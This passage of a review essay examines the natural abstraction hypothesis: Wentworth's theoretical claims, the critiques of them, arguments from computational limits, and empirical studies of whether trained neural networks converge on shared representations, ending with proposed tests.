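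Millidge agrees with much of this. He argues that when many parts interact noisily, their overall distribution tends towards a simple form with a few parameters, as sums of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve. Those parameters are enough to answer any question about the distribution as a whole, though not about a particular element. He calls them natural abstractions too. Wentworth adds that some agents discover their immediate goals late, like a player who learns the winning condition halfway through a board game. Until then, they do best to learn whatever is useful for many possible goals.

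*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) gives a case where this reply fails. Two agents play on a grid of 36 pixels, each of which they can turn black or white. The first scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while the second wants a white rim around a black middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably represent "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". They see the same board and have the same abilities, but they need different concepts. If each pixel starts out black or white at random, the pixels share no information, so the pool of natural latents is empty and all the concepts come from the goals.

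The game is a poor model of a gas or a gear, because nothing in it is chaotic or redundant. But it shows that useful concepts can exist without a natural latent, which is a problem for the definitional claim if it is meant to cover every concept. Some human concepts may be like this. "Kosher animal" reflects religious law as well as zoology, and "justice" probably depends a lot on human social instincts. One reader pointed out that if both agents played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. Similarly, an AI that never needed to keep kosher would still need the concept to predict people who do, but only because those people already use it.

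Charlie Steiner has raised the opposite problem, that there may be too many natural abstractions, many of them very similar. In *Take 5*, he adds that once a neural network has found one way to solve a problem, it gains nothing by finding a second, so two networks could settle on different abstractions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness is a matter of degree, and that a concept is more natural the more strongly it is favoured by learning algorithms that can learn about our universe efficiently. This gives a way to rank the candidates, but the ranking then depends on facts about learners as well as about the world.

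Mixtures of a gear's temperature and rotational speed are a hard case for the idea of a small pool of abstractions, since there are infinitely many ways to weight the two. An engineer who wants to predict when a bearing will fail might prefer a particular mixture, if heat and speed both wear it out. Wentworth claims that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, with gaps between them. His evidence is that people can learn a new word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to distinguish its meaning from a vast number of similar ones. This is good evidence that people share a short list of candidate meanings, but the list could come from human brains rather than from the way noise destroys information.

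### Observers

*Abstractions are not Natural* also asks what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. If an agent with a colour camera has the concept "blue" and one with a black-and-white camera doesn't, defenders will attribute this to the camera. If someone who has never seen a laptop lacks the concept, defenders will attribute this to the environment. A tarantula's brain prevents it from ever understanding "Bulgaria". An agent with unlimited memory could play the pixel game from a complete table of instructions, without any concepts. The post argues that if the hypothesis covers only minds with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

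In the comments, Wentworth agreed that minds must share most of their environment to converge on the same abstractions. Their senses can differ, but the more they differ, the more capable the minds must be before they converge. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. Wentworth did not require similar goals or selection pressures. He said one of the clearest ways to prove him wrong would be to show that minds failed to converge because these differed, as long as the goals rewarded general abilities and the minds had acquired them. Weaker minds might use only some of the natural abstractions, but should still draw them from the same discrete set.

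He also explained why capable minds would use natural abstractions. A mind can simulate everything in detail, which is correct but takes an enormous amount of computing power, or it can use bad abstractions, which take little computing power but give wrong predictions. He claimed that a mind has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computing power. This is a substantial claim that could turn out to be false, so the charge of triviality fails. But it makes "natural" depend partly on how much computing power the reasoning takes, which varies with the machinery that does it.

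Wentworth conceded more in his conversation with Soto. Soto said that an observer's senses determine which states of the world it can tell apart. A natural abstraction then summarises what those senses deliver, so an observer with different senses may have different abstractions. Wentworth agreed, but argued that general agents don't stop at the senses they start with. They build thermal cameras and other instruments, so the peculiarities of their original senses matter less and less. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it. He also suggested defining natural abstractions as good summaries for most observers, which would help only if most observers largely agreed.

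Even the description of a gas, Wentworth's favourite example, may depend on a choice by the observer. One critic of the hypothesis points out that in classical physics, the positions and velocities of the molecules vary continuously, so there are infinitely many exact states. To count them and define an entropy, physicists group them into cells, a step called coarse-graining, but the physics doesn't determine which cells to use. Without this step, the entropy of the exact probability distribution never increases. The critic concludes that nobody can derive the macroscopic description from the microscopic one alone.

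The argument is strongest for entropy, but even there it has limits. If physicists make every cell half as large, they add the same constant to the entropy of every state with the same number of molecules, so the differences between states don't change. The energy, the volume and the number of molecules don't depend on the cells. The observer does contribute imprecision, and without it there would be no reason to forget the details. But chaos makes the exact amount of imprecision almost irrelevant. If errors in predicting the molecules grow tenfold every nanosecond, an observer whose instruments are a million times more precise than another's can predict the details for only six nanoseconds longer. After that, both have to rely on the same few quantities. This is a good reply for gases, but it extends to other systems only as far as they are chaotic in the same way, and it doesn't explain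 why people have concepts such as "blue".

In recent years, Wentworth has expected natural abstractions to be convergent for "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", rather than for any mind. Such systems include brains shaped by evolution and neural networks trained by many small adjustments, but not a table of instructions that someone wrote by hand. He described this convergence as a stronger condition than being useful to many agents, since a gradual search can't reach every useful structure, but a weaker one than being indispensable. The narrower claim is easier to test, but some of the agreement between these systems might come from the way they develop. Chan and colleagues also noted that no theorem yet showed that selection leads to shared abstractions. When neural networks do converge, shared training data could also be the reason.

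### Computing power

Two minds can also have the same information in forms that neither can translate. Chan and his co-authors illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a function f that shuffles the possible values of X so that f(X) is easy to compute from X, but recovering X from f(X) is too slow to be practical. Since no two values of X give the same f(X), the mutual information between X and f(X) is as high as it can be. The definitions treat the two as equivalent, so if X is a natural latent, f(X) is one too. But when people say that an AI shares their concept of a tree, they mean that it would be fairly easy to match the two concepts up. Wentworth agreed entirely with this criticism, and said in 2023 that the representation of abstractions had been his main project for the past month.

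Usable information, also called V-information, is a way to measure what a limited observer can get out of some data. V stands for the set of prediction methods that the observer is able to run. Let H_V(Y) be the average error, in bits, of the best method in V for predicting Y without any data, and let H_V(Y|X) be the average error of the best method that can look at X. The usable information is the improvement:

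I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only fast methods, the two can be very different. For example, suppose Y is the parity of a randomly chosen half of the bits in X, and the observer knows which bits were chosen. An observer who has X can calculate Y quickly, so the usable information is 1 bit. By a standard result in cryptography, a fast method that has only f(X) can guess Y only negligibly better than chance, so the usable information is practically zero. The ordinary mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

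Usable information would be a more realistic basis for a theory of shared concepts, but the existing proofs don't automatically apply to it. The telephone theorem requires that information never increase along the chain, but usable information can increase. For example, one layer might contain X and the next f(X), from which a limited observer can't recover X. If a very powerful computer then recovers X for the third layer, the usable information about X falls and then rises again, so it isn't guaranteed to settle down for a limited observer.

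The translation theorem is less vulnerable to limits on computing power. Suppose Alice can quickly read her natural latent off X1, and Bob can quickly generate realistic examples of X1 from his. Bob can then translate by generating one example and applying Alice's method to it. In the exact case, his latent determines hers, so any example he generates will give the right answer. Bob's latent therefore can't be a one-way scrambling of Alice's, because this procedure would unscramble it quickly, which is impossible by assumption. The one-way permutation can block translation only if Bob can't easily generate examples of X1 from his latent. This may often be true of real minds. People can recognise a face without being able to draw it, and an AI might recognise trees without being able to generate one.

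*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* comes closest to building computation into the definition. It replaces probabilities with the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the data, and recovers versions of both conditions and of the main theorem. But it limits only a program's length, not its running time. A very short program can reverse a one-way permutation f by trying every possible X until one fits, so X and f(X) still count as nearly equivalent. The reviewer who called categories partly value-laden asked whether the results would hold with efficiently computable measures of complexity, and complained that the post contained no rigorous example of the new latents. Anyone defining natural latents for observers with limited time would have to address both points.

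## What experiments have tested and what they could settle

Nearly all the published evidence comes from comparing minds with each other. Such comparisons can test the universality claim, but they can't settle the definition, because minds could agree on concepts that fit none of the formulas. To test the definitional claim, researchers must first apply a formula to some part of the world, without looking at any mind, and then check whether minds have learned what it picks out.

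### Wentworth's simulations

In 2021, Wentworth tested abstractability in a simulation of 50,000 variables spread over a plane. Each variable was a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus normally distributed noise. He thought of this as a rough model of a solid object, whose parts exert forces on one another and move randomly because of heat. He picked two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and asked how many numbers it takes to summarise all the information one gives about the other.

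In a linear system like this, the size of the summary can be calculated from the covariance matrix, a table with a row for each variable in one neighbourhood and a column for each variable in the other. Each entry measures how strongly those two variables vary together. A standard method splits the table into separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, and the size of the summary is the number of nonzero singular values. In Wentworth's Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the five largest singular values are about 598,000, 121, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. He attributed values of about 0.001 and below to rounding errors. At most seven numbers, and probably about three, were enough to summarise more than a hundred variables.

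When he compared the first neighbourhood with a third one elsewhere, the two strongest patterns were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. So in this world, the choice of distant neighbourhood hardly mattered. The summary also stayed about the same size when the neighbourhood grew and its boundary got longer. In random networks with no spatial layout, where every variable is only a few steps from every other, the summaries needed ten or twelve numbers and matched less reliably.

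This is good evidence that a local, linear world has small summaries, but it's weaker evidence about the physical world. In a linear system, distant influence involves multiplying many matrices, which usually stretches a few directions far more than the rest, so one would expect the singular values to fall steeply. Covariance also depends on how widely the variables range, so a small singular value doesn't always mean little information is shared. And the experiment involved no minds, so it couldn't show whether anyone would learn these summaries.

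Wentworth hoped to extend the method to more complicated systems by treating them as linear within small regions, but this did not work for chaotic systems. The paths of a chaotic system spread apart and later loop back close to where they started. Which information survives depends on the whole loop, and a linear approximation covers only a short stretch of it. The method therefore failed on his favourite example, a gas, where chaos erases the details. Exact calculation is intractable in general, so he went back to theory.

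Two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that no major experiment had followed, although experiments had been the original reason for developing the theory. They thought that research on the insides of neural networks was already making more progress on universality. Wentworth replied that he was trying to find the right answers quickly rather than to build a defensible case. He had used the definition based on distance to run some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. But he said the details he was still unsure about also made it hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing. That is a reasonable excuse for delaying a test, but it left the definition with little experimental support.

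In *The Plan* (2025), his annual research update, Wentworth says he would like to see researchers train networks with several architectures on images or video of real physical systems, work out what each network represents and how, and look for convergence. The update reports no results from such a study. Wentworth spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on natural latents, and by 2025 he was looking for the next way to make progress on the theory. One commenter thought he was generalising from too few examples and should first study particular words in detail.

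### Do trained networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared many trained networks and proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The researchers compared vision and language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, then did the same for the captions with a language model. They scored each pair of models by the average fraction of the two lists that matched, a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. More capable language models scored higher.

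The scores were low. For one pair of models on this dataset, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, report an overlap of 0.135, or between one and two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Some measures are also biased towards large models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider networks can look more alike by chance, and that deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image to measure how high the scores could get by chance.

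Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction greatly weakened the trend for measures of overall layout. For linear CKA, one of these measures, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement about which items are related also extends to the whole dataset, but weakens when the measure requires distances to match.

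The strongest evidence against convergence comes from larger datasets. In a set of 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In a set of millions, its nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of candidates to 15 million, overlap between vision and language fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap within pairs of vision models and within pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger datasets. Agreement between vision and language was stable only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the dataset, and that version of the measure tests for broad categories. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, and recent ones no longer followed the earlier trend on reasoning benchmarks.

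A later study found that the trend depends on the captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3. With detailed captions written by people, overlap had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.73 with scores on a test of science questions, but no significant correlation with scores on school mathematics problems. With the Wikipedia captions, the correlation with MMLU was only 0.46. With the detailed captions, some pairs of separately trained models reached an overlap above 0.3, higher than CLIP's, even though CLIP is trained to match images with captions. But the study used 1,024 images and ten neighbours, so its result supports the trend for broad categories and doesn't rebut the finding about fine detail.

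Broad agreement is roughly what we would expect from redundancy. If an image and its caption are the two observables, a natural latent contains only what each reveals, such as "car", and leaves out a pose that the caption doesn't mention. But missing detail doesn't fully explain why the agreement is only broad. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the captions, agreement levelled off after 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models.

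Even this doesn't refute the definition, because relabeling a natural latent's values doesn't change the latent, whereas all these scores depend on how a network arranges its representations. Two networks could contain identical information about cars and still differ in which cars they represent as most alike. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by the whole set of similarity tests they pass. For natural latents, a more relevant test would be whether we can predict the value of a concept in one network from the internal state of another.

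### Shared data and shared pressures

Convergence could also come from the way networks learn. In 2025, Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang proved a strong form of it for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. Two such networks with different depths and widths, trained on different data, end up with the same representation in every layer, up to a rotation. Most solutions that fit the data equally well lack this property, but the noisy, finite steps of training favour the ones that have it. Ziyin and Chuang describe at least six ways the result can break. For instance, if the steps were vanishingly small, the final representation would depend on each network's starting point.

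Architecture can give networks similar representations even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA similarity of 0.612. The average for untrained models with random weights was higher, at 0.864. A high score is therefore not enough to show that two networks have learned the same thing about the world. The result doesn't show that trained models agree only because of their architecture, since training may have replaced one kind of similarity with another.

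*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, makes this into a general alternative to natural abstraction. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both needed to swim fast and both started with a spine. Squid and octopuses, which have no spine, look quite different. Similarly, minds may develop the same abstractions because they learn from similar data under similar pressures, such as the need to save memory. If the data or pressures change, their abstractions may no longer match.

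The post's best example is image recognition. Ordinary classifiers usually agree with people about photographs, but a change that people barely notice can make one label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and made the white of the cloud into snow. So the human-like concept of a mountain depended partly on the classifier's design, even though the photographs were the same.

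One commenter replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal. If so, the two hypotheses are hard to tell apart for abstractions that need only those pressures. They differ when agreement also requires similar senses, architectures or human-made data. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the senses, architecture or data one at a time and see which concepts remain.

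Few studies come close to this, because most vision and language models learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) is a partial exception. It compared models of molecules, materials and proteins that had different architectures, training tasks and kinds of input, and found that their representations became more alike as their performance improved. This is better evidence that the world itself contributes to convergence, since it doesn't rely on captions or personal photographs. But people still chose which substances to study and how to describe them, and the study didn't test whether the shared representations were natural latents.

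### Learning words from a few examples

Wentworth and Lorell also cite children's ability to learn a word from a few examples as evidence of convergence. A rough calculation shows why children need a shortlist of possible meanings to do this.

If objects differ in only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million kinds of object. A word could apply to any set of these kinds, so it has about 2 to the power of a million possible meanings. A child with no prior preference among these meanings would need about a million yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. With a shortlist of 1,000 meanings, ten well-chosen answers would be enough.

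The argument supports universality among people much more strongly than among all minds, because similar brains could produce the shared shortlist, and languages may keep the words that children find easy to learn. It also gives no reason to prefer one formula over another, since any formula that produced a suitable shortlist would explain the same facts.

A better version would use networks that learned without words. If networks with unfamiliar senses and architectures could learn human words from a few examples, brains alone would no longer explain the shortlist. To test the definition as well, researchers would have to check whether words for natural latents took fewer examples to learn than equally common words for other things that are just as easy to see.

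### A direct test

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell suggested finding natural latents in data by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. This works because the original, stochastic conditions treat the latent and the two observables symmetrically. For measured variables A, B and C, the conditional mutual informations I(A;B|C), I(A;C|B) and I(B;C|A) should all be close to zero. The next step is to calculate the constraint the variables share, meaning a quantity that each of them determines on its own.

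Suppose three thermometers measure a room whose temperature follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation 100 times that of each thermometer's random error. Any two readings share about 6.1 bits of information. Given the third reading, they still share about 0.21 bits, because the third reading also has an error. More precise thermometers don't remove this remainder, but they make it a smaller fraction of the information the two readings share. The constraint might be the temperature rounded coarsely enough that the thermometers nearly always agree on the rounded value.

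Unrelated coin tosses and copies of a file also pass the test, so the constraint must carry substantial information while being much smaller than the variables. The search also takes a lot of computation, because a thousand variables form about 166 million triples. Conditional mutual information is also hard to estimate when each variable is a large patch of an image.

The remaining steps would test whether neural networks and people pick up on the constraint. Researchers could train several networks on the data without telling them about the constraint, then use a simple classifier to try to read its value from each network's internal state. A more complex classifier might calculate the constraint itself. Changing the internal state would show whether the network uses that value. Researchers could also show people examples with different values of the constraint and check whether those people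 already have a word for the difference or can learn one quickly. Constraints should do better in these tests than other quantities of similar size and complexity.

Nobody appears to have published a test that includes all these steps. So far, the successes of natural latents are mostly theorems and examples, such as temperature, where people already knew the answer.

### Results that would count against the definition

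The most direct counterexample would be a concept that very different minds share but that is not even approximately a natural latent. "Oak" may already be one if the observables are all the trees in the mixed forest. A defender of the definition could reply that the observables should include only oaks, or could switch to condensation. But if defenders can choose the observables after seeing the concept, no result could count against them, because anything is an exact natural latent between two copies of itself. Experimenters would therefore have to choose the observables and the largest acceptable errors in advance.

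A strong natural latent that capable systems ignore would also be a problem, and it's easy to construct one by changing the earlier parity latent to count only the bits in a hidden set of positions. A network would probably never find this latent. As a commenter on *The Plan* points out, the usual way of training networks takes exponentially long to learn the parity of a hidden set, because a partly correct solution performs no better than a wrong one.

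This result counts against the claim that learners find every natural latent. It is weaker evidence against Wentworth's narrower claim about systems that develop through many small adjustments, and he already wants to exclude quantities that can be lost when one bit is missing. A more damaging result would be that most networks use something else instead of a latent that is easy to learn, improves predictions and can still be determined when some inputs are missing.

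A simulation could also test information at a distance against redundancy. Suppose an artificial video has the same lighting across the whole scene, while certain pairs of neighbouring patches share a detail found nowhere else. The lighting qualifies under both definitions, but the detail qualifies only under redundancy, because it is repeated within each pair and irrelevant far away. If networks with different architectures all learned the detail, information at a distance would be too narrow a definition. If they learned only the lighting, even when the detail was just as easy to learn and just as useful for prediction, information at a distance would look like the better definition.

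The training task could determine the result, because a network that fills in missing patches benefits more from learning local details than one that predicts distant parts of the scene. The experiment would therefore need to include several tasks. If the shared concepts changed with each task, that would favour the convergent abstraction hypothesis over both definitions.
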